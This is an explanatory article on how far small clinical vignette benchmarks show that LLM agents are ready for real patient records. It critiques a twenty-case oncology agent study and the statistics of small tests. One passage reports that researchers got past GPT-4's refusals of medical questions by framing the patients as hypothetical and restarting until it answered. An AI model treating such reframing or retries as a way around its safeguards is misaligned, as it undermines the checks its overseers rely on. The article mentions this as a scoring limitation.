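# Small clinical vignette benchmarks and the readiness of LLM agents for real patient records

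## Vignettes, patient records and LLM agents

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Hospitals and software companies are using these models for medical tasks, from summarising charts to preparing orders. To test whether a model is good enough for this work, researchers usually give it a set of short written patient cases, compare its answers with a key and publish the percentage it got right. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026), an article introducing a report on the state of the field, warns that many claims of physician-level performance rest on narrow tests that leave out the uncertainty and missing information of everyday care. Comparing a written case with a real chart is the easiest way to see how much these tests leave out.

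### What an agent does

An LLM agent is a large language model that chooses and calls tools over several steps to complete a task. A tool is any function that other software runs when the model calls it, such as a search of laboratory results. "Chatbots say things. AI agents can do things," said the Stanford physician Jonathan Chen in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025).

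*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), from Chen's group, is one of the first tests of LLM agents that work with patient records, and it uses pneumonia to explain how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot can list the standard antibiotics, while an agent could work out a particular patient's risk score, check her allergies and other drugs, look up her earlier culture results, and queue the prescription for a doctor to sign.

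An LLM agent works in a loop. A clinician types a request, and the model picks a function and fills in the details, such as a search for potassium results under a given patient number. The surrounding software runs the search and adds the raw result to the model's input. The model then chooses whether to search again, make an entry in the record, or give a final answer. Jiang and colleagues gave their agents nine functions and at most eight rounds. In one of their tasks, the agent looks up the latest potassium level and, if it is low, orders 10 milliequivalents of replacement for every 0.1 below the target of 3.5. A patient at 3.2 should get 30 milliequivalents, but an agent that finds the wrong result or miscalculates orders the wrong dose.

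Agents in that test search and place orders through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard format and interface that software uses to read from and write to many electronic health records. FHIR sorts information into types, such as "Observation" for a laboratory result, "MedicationRequest" for a prescription and "Condition" for a diagnosis. Most commercial record vendors support FHIR, so an agent that can use it in a test can at least use the kind of interface found in hospitals.

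### One patient on paper and in the record

A vignette is a short written patient case prepared for teaching or testing, with the relevant facts already gathered. A patient record is all the notes, results, orders, images and codes that a health system stores about a patient, usually in an electronic health record (EHR).

A vignette about an invented patient, Ruth Hallam, aged 68, might describe a woman with heart failure and chronic kidney disease who has felt tired and weak in the legs for two weeks. She takes bisoprolol and lisinopril, and a cardiologist added spironolactone a month ago. Her potassium is 6.1 mmol/L, when it should be no higher than about 5. Her creatinine, a blood marker that rises as the kidneys fail, has gone from 1.3 to 1.9 mg/dL. The question is what caused this and what her doctor should do. The expected answer is that lisinopril and spironolactone together, in someone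 with weak kidneys, have raised her potassium to a dangerous level, and that the doctor should treat it at once and stop both drugs for now.

Here is the same woman on the same day, with her record alongside.

| | Vignette | Patient record |
|---|---|---|
| History | Heart failure, chronic kidney disease | Eleven years of notes; the line "no kidney disease", true in 2017, recurs in every annual review since |
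| Symptoms | Two weeks of tiredness and weak legs | "Fatigue" in today's note; the weak legs only in a telephone message from last week |
| Medicines | Bisoprolol, lisinopril, spironolactone | Clinic list: bisoprolol, lisinopril 10 mg. Pharmacy list: bisoprolol, lisinopril 20 mg. Spironolactone only in a faxed letter, a scanned image |
| Creatinine | Up from 1.3 to 1.9 mg/dL | 1.3 mg/dL from the hospital's laboratory; "168", with no unit, from an outside one that uses a different code |
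| Potassium | 6.1 mmol/L | 4.6 mmol/L five months ago; the laboratory rejected today's sample as damaged |

To turn the record in the right-hand column into the vignette in the left, somebody had to open the fax, work out that 168 was in micromoles per litre (equivalent to the vignette's 1.9), ignore a sentence that had been false for years, and discard nearly everything else. The vignette also includes a potassium result, which the record lacks. A doctor with only the record should order an urgent repeat blood test, but the vignette's answer key might well mark that wrong.

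One-page cases resemble the real summaries that clinicians prepare before a tumour board, the meeting at which specialists discuss how to treat a cancer patient. *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* describes the usual contents: a prose description, a timeline of treatments and important test results, and supporting material such as imaging reports. But a person has to compile that summary from the patient's chart, and a model that receives only the finished page does not have to do that work.

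### The state of real records

Ruth's record may look like a caricature. Each of its faults is common, though, and researchers have counted several of them.

Of the ways patient records differ from vignettes, copied text is probably the best measured. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) analysed 104 million notes that staff at Penn Medicine, a large health system in Pennsylvania, wrote about nearly two million adult patients over six years. Their program slid a ten-word window along each note and flagged any stretch that had already appeared in that patient's notes. Half of all the words (50.1%) were duplicates, and the share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Steinkamp and colleagues attribute this to the software rather than to laziness, because it requires a new document for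 every visit and copying is the main way to keep an important fact in view. Staff can copy errors just as easily, and an error can spread until nobody can correct every instance. The figures come from a single health system, and they probably undercount duplication because the method catches only word-for-word repetition.

In the same study, the median record had 4,285 words, few enough for a current LLM to read at once. The mean was almost four times that, and the longest record had 6.6 million words. Patients with long illnesses presumably have the longer records, and they are the ones doctors would most like help with. The useful facts are also scattered across many notes. A telephone note contained 42 new words on average, so a reader has to open about a dozen to find 500 new words.

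Patient records can also be incomplete. *Missing Clinical Information in NHS hospital outpatient clinics* reports that doctors had to make decisions without key information for 15% of 1,161 patients. Much more is missing about care given elsewhere, at least in the United States. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model*, compared a Florida network's records with insurance claims for the same patients and found that the records captured on average only 20% of their visits and hospital stays. In a Louisiana network the figure was about 31%. Both averages exclude patients with no captured care, who would lower them. An agent could read such a record without error and still not know that another hospital changed the patient's treatment last month.

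Medication lists usually contradict each other, at least for older patients on many drugs. Practice nurses in the Netherlands visited such patients at home and wrote down what they said they were taking. *Discrepancies in prescribed medications* (Bosch-Lenders, Stoffers and colleagues, 2026) compared those lists with the family doctor's and the pharmacist's. The three lists disagreed about at least one drug for 526 of 732 patients (71.9%). About a third of the discrepancies were differences in dose, and another third were drugs that only the patient mentioned. The visits took place between 2010 and 2012, and record systems may have improved since.

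The codes and units on laboratory results can be inconsistent, even though they make the results look tidier than notes. A single test, such as troponin T, can have dozens of local codes at each hospital, according to *What Every Reader Should Know About Studies Using Electronic Health Record Data*. In *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson (2026) examined 6.3 billion results from cancer patients in the database of their employer, the data company ConcertAI. Before cleaning, 73.1% of the results had the correct unit, meaning the one the company had chosen for that test, and about 7% had no unit. Some of the rest had harmless synonyms for the correct unit, but a synonym can still cause errors when a program compares two numbers. FHIR does not prevent these problems, because it provides fields for the code and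 the unit but a hospital can fill in either one wrongly.

Some information never reaches a coded field. *Deployment of a Free-Text Analytics Platform* reports that a patient's record at University College London Hospitals may be spread over scanned documents, text files and databases. It also reports an audit there in which the structured problem list contained only 62.3% of the key diagnoses of patients admitted with known or suspected COVID-19. An agent that relied only on that list would have missed more than a third of them. Faxes also persist because record systems still exchange data poorly. According to *Salience of Medical Concepts of Inside Clinical Texts and Outside Medical Records*, at specialist centres that handle faxes properly, a nurse or care coordinator goes through the scanned pages by hand before the appointment.

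Notes can also be wrong. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) surveyed patients with access to their visit notes. One in five of those who had read a note reported a mistake, and 40% of these thought the mistake was serious. Only about a fifth of the 136,815 people contacted replied, and people who had found an error may have been more likely to reply, so the true rate could be lower.

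### The answer key and the mix of patients

The reference standard is the answer treated as correct when a system is scored, together with the procedure that produced it. The procedure matters because doctors disagree. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* that two qualified people independently write the reference decision for each case, that a third settle any disagreements, and that the published test include a note of what they disagreed about.

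Even a careful panel may be unable to find a single correct answer, because there may not be one. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* points out that sound reasoning from the same facts can lead to different decisions, since patients want different things and risks trade off against one another. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) propose that panels define a range of acceptable practice instead of one fixed answer. They would also score how an agent reaches its diagnosis, because a correct diagnosis after needless or badly ordered tests is worth less than one reached efficiently.

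An agent's overall accuracy can depend on case mix, the proportions of different kinds of patient in a test set or clinic. Suppose an agent is right about 95% of straightforward patients and 60% of complicated ones. It will score 91.5% on a test where one case in ten is complicated, but the same agent will be right 77.5% of the time in a clinic where half the patients are complicated.

### Four things "ready" can mean

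Calling a medical agent ready can mean any of four things: that it knows the medicine, reads a chart correctly, completes a task in the record system, or improves care. People easily confuse these claims, but a test of one does not test the next.

Ruth's vignette tests whether the agent can apply the medical knowledge that lisinopril and spironolactone both raise potassium and that failing kidneys make this worse. Reading her chart correctly requires other skills, such as finding the scanned fax, questioning the copied line about her kidneys, and noticing that today's potassium result is missing. An agent could have all the medical knowledge it needs and still fail to open the fax.

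Completing the task means ordering a repeat blood test for the right patient under the right code, and alerting someone if the matter is urgent. Yao and colleagues give the example of a patient who writes in about worsening breathlessness after a change of medication. A conventional test may reward a clear and accurate explanation, even though the important thing was to pass the message to a clinician immediately.

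Whether any of this improves care depends on people as well as software. A nurse has to see the alert and believe it, and Ruth has to come back for the blood test. Yao and colleagues hold that even good results from simulated work support claims only about the simulation, and that claims about time saved, safety or patients' health need studies that follow real clinical work as it happens.

The claims are related. An agent that fails Ruth's vignette is unlikely to manage her chart, so a low score is informative, and a high score rules out one way of failing. But passing a later test doesn't also prove the earlier claims. In the potassium task described above, the instructions already included the dosing rule and the drug's code, so an agent could get full marks with very little medical knowledge.

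Most published evidence concerns knowledge. A Stanford HAI article compares judging clinical readiness by exam results to judging a driver by the written test. It cites a review in *JAMA* which found that only 5% of evaluations used real patient data. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) tabulates recent comparisons of AI systems with physicians. The systems often match or beat the physicians, but most of the studies used simulated vignettes or structured case narratives. The supplement concludes that these studies do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

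Some of these test sets are also very small. The developers of one well-known oncology agent tested it on twenty written cases. Suppose an agent gets nine in ten right on a few dozen vignettes. What can we infer from that about how well it will read a chart like Ruth's, whether it will place the right order, and whether she will be better off?

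## What the twenty-case oncology study measured

A team centred on Dresden University of Technology built the oncology agent and tested it on the twenty written cases. Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, report that the agent reached correct clinical conclusions "in 91.0% of cases". The university's press release, *AI agents for oncology* (TU Dresden, 2025), repeats the figure.

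Readers can check that figure in some detail. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agents for Clinical Decision Making in Oncology* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2024), a preprint with eleven cases, described the agent a year earlier. It includes the agent's answers and every mark the graders gave.

### From the vignette to the answer

The agent runs on an old version of GPT-4, from January 2024. It has two tools for scans. GPT-4 Vision writes a radiology report from an image, and MedSAM outlines a tumour inside a given box, which yields its area. Three classifiers analyse a microscope slide of the tumour. Two predict whether the genes KRAS and BRAF are mutated, which affects the choice of drugs, and the third predicts microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair that makes immunotherapy more likely to work. GPT-4 can also use a calculator and search Google, the medical literature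 index PubMed and OncoKB, a database that matches mutations to drugs. GPT-4 chooses which of these tools to call. A separate step then always searches about 6,800 guideline documents and clinical scores.

One of the invented patients, Ms. Xing, is 33 and has bile duct cancer. Surgeons removed the tumour, and she had six months of chemotherapy. In September 2023 an MRI showed a single new tumour in her liver, and she started two other drugs. Her vignette includes the radiologist's report on that scan and a laboratory report listing a BRAF mutation, a fusion of the genes CD74 and ROS1, and high microsatellite instability. She has now had a second scan. Her doctor asks the agent whether the tumour has grown and, if so, which treatments to propose at the next day's tumour board. The doctor also asks it to check Google and PubMed.

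GPT-4 sent both scans to MedSAM, which returned areas of 133 and 518, and then used the calculator to find that the tumour had grown to 3.89 times its earlier area. OncoKB returned a pair of drugs for the BRAF mutation and several for the gene fusion. A Google search found another combination, and a PubMed search found nothing specific to her cancer. The slide classifiers' results matched the laboratory's for BRAF but not for microsatellite instability, where they gave a probability of 0.89 that the tumour did not have it.

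To search the guidelines, the program split the question into about a dozen smaller ones, fetched forty passages for each and kept the best ten. GPT-4 then wrote an answer with citations. It reported that the disease had progressed and listed the targeted drugs and a second-line chemotherapy. It also pointed out the conflict over microsatellite instability and advised resolving it, since immunotherapy would be an option if the laboratory was right.

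The graders' combined verdict was that none of this answer's eleven statements had a fault, and the answer covered seven of the eight points the team was looking for. The missing point was the question of why Ms. Xing's earlier treatment had left out durvalumab, an immunotherapy drug.

### What the case writers had already done

Ms. Xing's case took eight successful tool calls, the most of any patient in the preprint. But MedSAM requires the tumour's location on the image as input, and her vignette supplies it as four pixel coordinates for each scan. An ordinary radiology report instead describes a tumour by its size and its place in the organ. The coordinates also reveal part of the answer, because the first box measures 15 by 25 pixels and the second 50 by 50. A reader could guess without opening either scan that the tumour had grown.

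Ferber and colleagues state that the agent could derive or produce everything it needed for its tool calls from the text of the case. All twenty patients are fictional, and most have cancers of the bowel, pancreas, bile duct or liver. Each case includes one or two single slices from a CT or MRI scan, although a full CT series can contain hundreds. Most of the slices came from the university hospital in Aachen, where a radiologist who knew nothing else about the study picked them. This prevented the team from choosing those images to suit the agent, but the agent still received slices that a person had already judged relevant. The file names included the scan dates, so the agent could put the scans in order.

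Ruth Hallam's doctor had to find a faxed letter, reconcile two medication lists and notice that a result was missing. None of the printed vignettes requires anything like that, though some contain contradictions, such as the one about Ms. Xing's tumour. The team acknowledges this, noting that handling long texts will matter more once the information is spread over hundreds of documents instead of contained in a one-page vignette.

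### The scores and their denominators

The study has several scores, and each counts something different.

| Measure | What the team counted | Result for twenty cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Tool calls the cases required | 56 of 64 (87.5%) |
| Correctness | Statements in the answers | 223 of 245 (91.0%) |
| Wrong but not harmful | Statements in the answers | 16 of 245 (6.5%) |
| Harmful | Statements in the answers | 6 of 245 (2.4%) |
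| Completeness | Points the team expected in the answers | 95 of 109 (87.2%) |
| Helpfulness | Questions and instructions from the doctor | 63 of 67 (94.0%) |
| Citations | References that supported the statement | 194 of 257 (75.5%) |

The tool score is the easiest to interpret. The agent succeeded at every required call it attempted but left out eight. It also made two unnecessary calls, both of which failed. With a slightly shortened prompt, Llama-3 70B completed 39.1% of the required calls and Mixtral 8x7B only 7.8%, so the task wasn't trivial for models of the time. A successful call did not always help the doctor. In the preprint by Ferber and colleagues, the agent's searches of OncoKB and Google for a patient called Mr. Doe count as two successes, but the graders marked the doctor's instructions to look up drugs in databases and online as unfulfilled.

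"Harmful" means advice that the graders, using their clinical judgement, thought could hurt the patient. Mrs. Adams, for example, had developed high blood pressure on bevacizumab, a drug that blocks the growth of blood vessels. The agent suggested that doctors might switch her to aflibercept or ramucirumab if they could not control her blood pressure. Both drugs also block blood vessel growth and can raise blood pressure, which is presumably why two graders called the suggestion harmful and a third called it wrong.

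The citation score matters because references are supposed to let a doctor check the answer. Of the 257 references, 59 were unrelated to the statement they followed, and another four contradicted it. In total, about one in four references did not support the statement.

### Ninety-one per cent of what?

The 91 per cent figure is a share of graded statements, not of cases, since 91 per cent of twenty patients would be 18.2 patients. The team divided each answer into statements, ending each one at a citation or a change of topic. The press release makes a similar mistake with the citations, reporting three-quarters of the references as three-quarters of the "responses".

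The difference is large because each answer contains an average of 12.25 statements. The 22 faulty statements across twenty patients average 1.1 per patient. If every statement had a 91.0% chance of being correct, independently of the others, only about 32% of patients would get an answer without a fault (0.910 to the power of 12.25).

Faults may not occur independently. The 91.0% figure would be the same if they were all in the two worst answers, leaving eighteen patients with a faultless answer, or spread evenly, so that no patient had one. The six harmful statements could have affected anywhere from one to six patients.

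The preprint's table of ratings covers the first eleven patients. Four graders marked each of 140 statements, and their combined verdict was that eight were faulty, though the preprint's text gives nine. Those eight were spread across seven answers, so the other four patients' answers had no faults. If the faults had been independent, about five answers would have had none. The faults therefore did not cluster much, and the estimate that a third of all twenty answers were faultless looks reasonable.

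How many answers count as faultless also depends heavily on how many graders have to object.

| A statement is faulty if | Statements correct | Answers with no faulty statement |
|---|---|---|
| any of the four graders objects | 129 of 140 (92.1%) | 1 of 11 |
| at least two object (the study's rule) | 132 of 140 (94.3%) | 4 of 11 |
| at least three object | 138 of 140 (98.6%) | 9 of 11 |

The score per statement barely moves, while the number of faultless answers goes from one to nine.

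The answers for four patients had no faults under the study's rule. Of these, only the answers for Mr. Taylor and Mr. Zu also included every point the team expected.

Scoring by statement also rewards padding. Many of the statements are advice that is hard to get wrong, such as monitoring the patient regularly or discussing the plan with her. Every answer in the preprint ends by asking for more information, and the graders accepted all eleven of these requests, including one that asked Mrs. Williams's doctor to supply search terms. If the agent had added five safe sentences like these to each of its twenty answers, it would have scored 323 out of 345, or 93.6%, with the same 22 faults.

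The study did not measure whether each plan as a whole would have given the patient the right treatment. Neither the score per statement nor the count of faultless answers can replace that judgment, so the results do not show that the agent failed two-thirds of its patients. An oncologist can skip a weak suggestion in point seven of a treatment plan if the first three points are sound, and many human consultants would probably also fail a test that required perfection.

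### Who marked the answers

Four clinicians with oncology experience graded everything independently. All four are also authors on the study, and one of them, Dyke Ferber, designed and ran the experiments. The article's introduction calls the evaluation blinded, but its methods section states that the investigators were not blinded when assessing outcomes. They drew up the lists of required tools and expected points without seeing the agent's answers, so those two scores are less open to bias than the 91.0%.

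When the graders split two against two, the team recorded the worse verdict. Six of the eight faults in the preprint's table came from such ties, so recording the better verdict would have left only two. The graders had different standards, with two of them rejecting eight statements each and another accepting all 140.

All four graders missed an error when they passed a sentence describing Mrs. Adams as a candidate for "continued" anti-EGFR therapy. Her vignette mentions no anti-EGFR drug. She was taking bevacizumab, which acts on a different target.

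A harder problem is that the grading accepted a slide classifier's predictions even when laboratory tests had found otherwise. Mrs. Smith was on panitumumab, which does not work against tumours with a KRAS mutation. A genetic test of her biopsy in May 2023 had found no such mutation. Nine months later, the classifier put the probability of one at 0.52, barely above even odds. The agent wrote that her cancer had acquired resistance and advised stopping the drug, and all four graders marked both statements correct. The team's list of expected points includes the new mutation as one of two reasons to stop. In the list for Ms. Xing, the team explicitly treats the classifier's prediction as the ground truth where it conflicts with the laboratory's report.

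Most doctors would want a proper genetic test before acting on a classifier's 0.52. No test could check that result here, because Mrs. Smith is fictional and the slide filed under her name came from a public archive of other people's tumours. "Correct" in this study can therefore mean that a statement follows from a tool's output. That is a reasonable way to test whether an agent uses its tools sensibly, which Ferber and colleagues describe as their main interest, and they add that the tools need separate validation. It does not measure how often the advice would be right for a real patient.

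The team ran each case only once because access to GPT-4 Vision was limited at the time. In a separate experiment, they changed the patients' age, sex and origin to make 300 variants and recorded which tools the agent called. Its choices varied most in cases that needed many tools, such as Ms. Xing's. A second run of her case might well have produced a different answer.

GPT-4 sometimes refused to answer because its safeguards restrict medical questions and images. To reduce refusals, the team presented the patients as hypothetical, and when the model still refused, they started again until it answered. The 91.0% therefore measures the accuracy of the answers the agent eventually gave and leaves out the refusals, which a doctor preparing for a tumour board would count as failures.

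### A baseline that could not see the scans

The abstract also reports that the tools raised "decision-making accuracy" from 30.3% to 87.2%. This is the completeness score, the share of the 109 expected points that each system supplied. GPT-4 alone supplied 33, and the full agent supplied 95. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) also describes the result as a marked improvement in decision-making accuracy.

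GPT-4 on its own had the vignette but no tools or guidelines, so it could not open the scans or slides. Many of the expected points depend on these images. In the preprint, 18 of the 67 points do little more than report what a scan or slide shows, for example that Mr. Lopez has tumours throughout his liver. Others follow from such findings, like the advice to stop a drug because the slide suggests a mutation. Without the images, a model could only guess at these points or describe what to do in each possible situation.

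The gap of 57 percentage points reflects at least three things: seeing the images, reading the guidelines, and choosing and combining tools well. Only the last is specific to an agent. The team could have separated them by giving plain GPT-4 the tool results as text, along with the same guideline passages. If it then scored close to 87%, the information would explain most of the gap. As it stands, the comparison confirms the expected result that a model does badly when it lacks the facts of the case.

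### From eleven cases to twenty

Most of the agent's scores were higher in the 2024 preprint. The team used the same version of GPT-4 for both versions of the study, and the clearest difference between them is the nine cases added after the preprint. The tumour measurements for Ms. Xing and Mr. Garcia are identical in both, which suggests that the team kept the original eleven cases and their results. If so, subtracting the preprint's totals from the later ones gives the scores for the nine new patients.

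| Measure | First eleven cases | All twenty | The nine added, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 97.0% | 87.5% | 24 of 31 (77.4%) |
| Correct statements | 93.6% | 91.0% | 92 of 105 (87.6%) |
| Expected points | 94.0% | 87.2% | 32 of 42 (76.2%) |
| Questions answered | 89.2% | 94.0% | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Supporting citations | 82.5% | 75.5% | 53 of 86 (61.6%) |

The last column is inferred by subtraction. The two versions describe slightly different settings for the randomness of GPT-4's output while it chooses tools, so the team may have rerun some of the old cases. If the subtraction is right, the agent did noticeably worse on the new patients in everything except answering the doctor's questions. It missed nearly a quarter of the required tool calls, compared with only one of 33 before.

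The new cases may have been harder, although they needed only slightly more tools each (3.4 against 3.0). Or the developers may have adjusted the agent while watching it work on the first eleven. They report choosing one setting by initial experimentation but don't say which cases they used. Developers nearly always tune a system on the examples they have, and it then tends to do better on those than on new ones. Nine patients are too few to distinguish these explanations or to rule out bad luck. With these patients included, the tool-use score published a year later was nearly ten points below the preprint's 97%, which shows how much a headline figure can change when the test set is this small.

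### How typical the study is

Ferber and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and do not present the agent as ready for patients. They name the small sample as the most notable limitation and ask for much broader studies of safety and benefit in real clinical work. They explain that they used only twenty cases because each one takes careful manual work and data protection rules make it hard to send real patients' data to a commercial cloud service. They also acknowledge that some of the public images may have been in GPT-4 Vision's training data. The abstract ends with a stronger claim, that the findings establish "a robust foundation for deploying" such systems. The press release places the caution further down and confusingly describes the patients as "real-world, simulated".

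Another review, *Precision oncology*, describes the twenty-case study as the only one to offer direct evidence for truly autonomous agents in cancer care. Invented or historical cases are normal in this field. *Agentic AI in medicine* says agents for treatment planning are still largely confined to simulated or retrospective tests, and *Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs* classes the oncology studies as controlled demonstrations.

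Some medical agents have been tested on more than a couple of dozen invented patients. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* describes an agent that runs on a hospital's own computers and was tested on cases from MIMIC-IV, a research database of real hospital records. It identified the right disease out of seven in 90.04% of cases, and out of four in 83.8% on a second test. The first figure is almost the same as the Dresden agent's 91.0%, but it is based on diagnoses of real patients, while the Dresden figure is based on statements about invented ones. Picking one disease from a list of seven is also a much narrower task than planning treatment for Ms. Xing, so the two figures don't show which agent is better.

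## How much a few dozen cases can show

Testing on only twenty patients makes a score imprecise, and an unlucky set of patients lowers it as easily as a lucky set raises it. The small number of cases therefore does not by itself make scores too high, although critics of small medical benchmarks often assume it does. Scores are too high on average only when someone selects the high ones, for example when a developer keeps the best of several versions or a journal publishes the best of several studies.

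An experiment with an older kind of AI shows how imprecise a small test can be. In *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) trained a program to tell people with depression from healthy people by their brain scans. It was right about 61% of the time. They then scored the same program on a thousand random sets of 20 people, and its accuracy ranged from 35% to 95%. With sets of 100 people, it ranged from 51% to 79%.

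### The range around 18 out of 20

If an agent gets 18 of 20 patients right, its 90% score is only an estimate of its true accuracy, which is the share it would get right over an endless supply of similar patients. A confidence interval is the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with the observed score, given the number of cases.

The exact 95% interval for the agent's true accuracy runs from about 68% to 99%. An agent with a true accuracy of 68.3% would get 18 or more right only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 98.8% would get 18 or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. Accuracies outside that range would make the result even less likely. The score is therefore consistent with an agent that fails nearly one patient in three, or with one that fails about one in eighty. If the agent had got 180 out of 200 right, the interval would be about 85% to 94%.

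This calculation assumes that the twenty patients were drawn at random from the patients the agent will be used for. They were invented, and no interval can account for how they might differ from real patients.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) say in *Position*, a paper about small tests, that researchers who give an interval for a language model's score usually use a shortcut called the normal approximation. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. The interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of cases. For a score of 18 out of 20, this gives 77% to 103%.

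The upper limit of 103% is impossible. It arises because a bell curve is symmetrical, whereas an agent that scores 90% has much more room to do worse than to do better. With twenty cases, scores of 17, 18 and 19 all produce an upper limit above 100%. With a perfect score, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies that the agent never makes a mistake. The exact interval for 20 out of 20 is 83% to 100%.

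Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in results from a real 20-question test of tool use. In their simulations of 100-question tests, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is based on the spread expected at each possible true accuracy rather than at the observed score. For a score of 18 out of 20, both give a range of roughly 70% to 97%.

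Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the normal formula for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands. Medical tests of LLMs are usually much smaller. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* reviewed studies in which medical professionals graded the answers, and about 64% of them used 50 queries or fewer.

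### 245 statements about twenty patients

The oncology study's 91.0% is a share of 245 statements, for which the standard formula gives a confidence interval of 87% to 95%. That formula assumes the statements are independent, but they cover only twenty patients, and statements about the same patient depend on the same vignette, scans and tool results. For example, the two statements about Mrs. Smith's drug both relied on the same slide classifier, so they were probably right or wrong together.

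Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between observations in the same group. ρ is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Here m is the average number of statements per patient, 12.25. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 11.25 × 0.2 = 3.25, so the 245 statements carry about as much information as 75 independent ones. The interval then widens from 87–95% to 85–97%.

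The value of 0.2 for ρ is an assumption, because Ferber and colleagues do not report one. Measured values from other fields vary widely. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found a ρ of about 0.74 among maths problems that share a template and about 0.04 among programming tasks from the same software project. The table shows how each value would change the oncology result.

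| ρ | Effective number of statements | Interval, normal formula | Interval, Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 245 | 87–95% | 87–94% |
| 0.04 | 169 | 87–95% | 86–94% |
| 0.2 (assumed above) | 75 | 85–97% | 82–96% |
| 0.74 | 26 | 80–102% | 74–97% |

The study's first eleven cases suggest a ρ near the top of the table, because the eight faults were spread across seven answers. But eleven patients are too few to estimate ρ well.

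Longer answers would not solve the problem, because at a ρ of 0.2, twenty patients can never provide more information than 100 independent statements (20 divided by 0.2). Qiu found a similar result with the maths problems, where going from five to ten versions of each template reduced the spread of scores by only about 2%.

Grouping affects some tests more than others. Miller found that allowing for it tripled the standard error, the usual measure of a score's imprecision, on one reading test but raised it by only a tenth on another. In Qiu's most concentrated test, which had 100 maths problems from ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score about half the time. Statisticians can correct for grouping, but the usual corrections estimate the differences between groups from the test itself and work poorly when there are few groups. With one such correction, the intervals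 in Qiu's test still contained the true score only 85% of the time.

### When no harm appears

Suppose an agent advises twenty patients and none of the advice is harmful. If its true rate of harm is p, the chance of twenty harmless answers is (1 − p)^20. That chance falls to 5% when p is 13.9%. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, or one patient in seven.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer without a calculator. For n patients, the limit is the p at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, or 15% for twenty patients.

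Some researchers report a slightly higher limit for the same result because they use a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% in each tail. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for several kinds of inconsistency in an agent's orders. For the kinds they did not find in any of 20 groups of runs, they gave an upper limit of 16%.

The oncology agent's rate of harm is even less certain, and too uncertain for a hospital to plan around. Its six harmful statements could have been about anywhere from one to six patients. If they were all about one patient, the exact interval for the share of patients who would receive harmful advice is 0.1% to 25%; if they were about six, it is 12% to 54%.

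### Keeping the best of ten

Suppose developers test ten variants of an agent, with different prompts or settings, on the same twenty cases. Each variant has a true accuracy of 80%, and the developers publish the best score.

Each variant has a true accuracy of 80%, so it has a 21% chance of getting 18 or more of the 20 cases right. If the variants' results are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 90%. The best variant gets 18.5 right on average, or about 93%. Publishing only that score therefore overstates accuracy by about 13 points, even though all ten scores were measured correctly. More cases would reduce the error. With 200, the best of ten would average about 84%.

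Tuning an agent on the test cases can inflate its score more than choosing the best of several fixed versions. A developer reads a failed answer, adds an instruction that fixes it and runs the same cases again. The score goes up whether or not the instruction would help with other patients. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) shows that when developers choose among k versions fixed in advance and tested on n cases, the possible error grows roughly with √(log k / n). If they adapt each version to earlier results, it can grow with √(k/n), which rises much faster as k increases.

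Medical papers rarely give enough detail to show whether researchers revised their prompts on the test questions. The review *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* found that 136 articles, or 99.3% of those it covered, did not describe how the researchers had developed or tested their prompts. When a study compares several models, the best one may also have come first by chance. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that only 15 of the 82 radiology studies that compared three or more readers, human or machine, adjusted their significance tests for the number of comparisons.

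The evidence of selection is firmer outside medicine. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites a documented case in which Meta privately tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a public ranking platform and released the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this practice on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by head-to-head comparisons. In the simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best rating by about 50 points.

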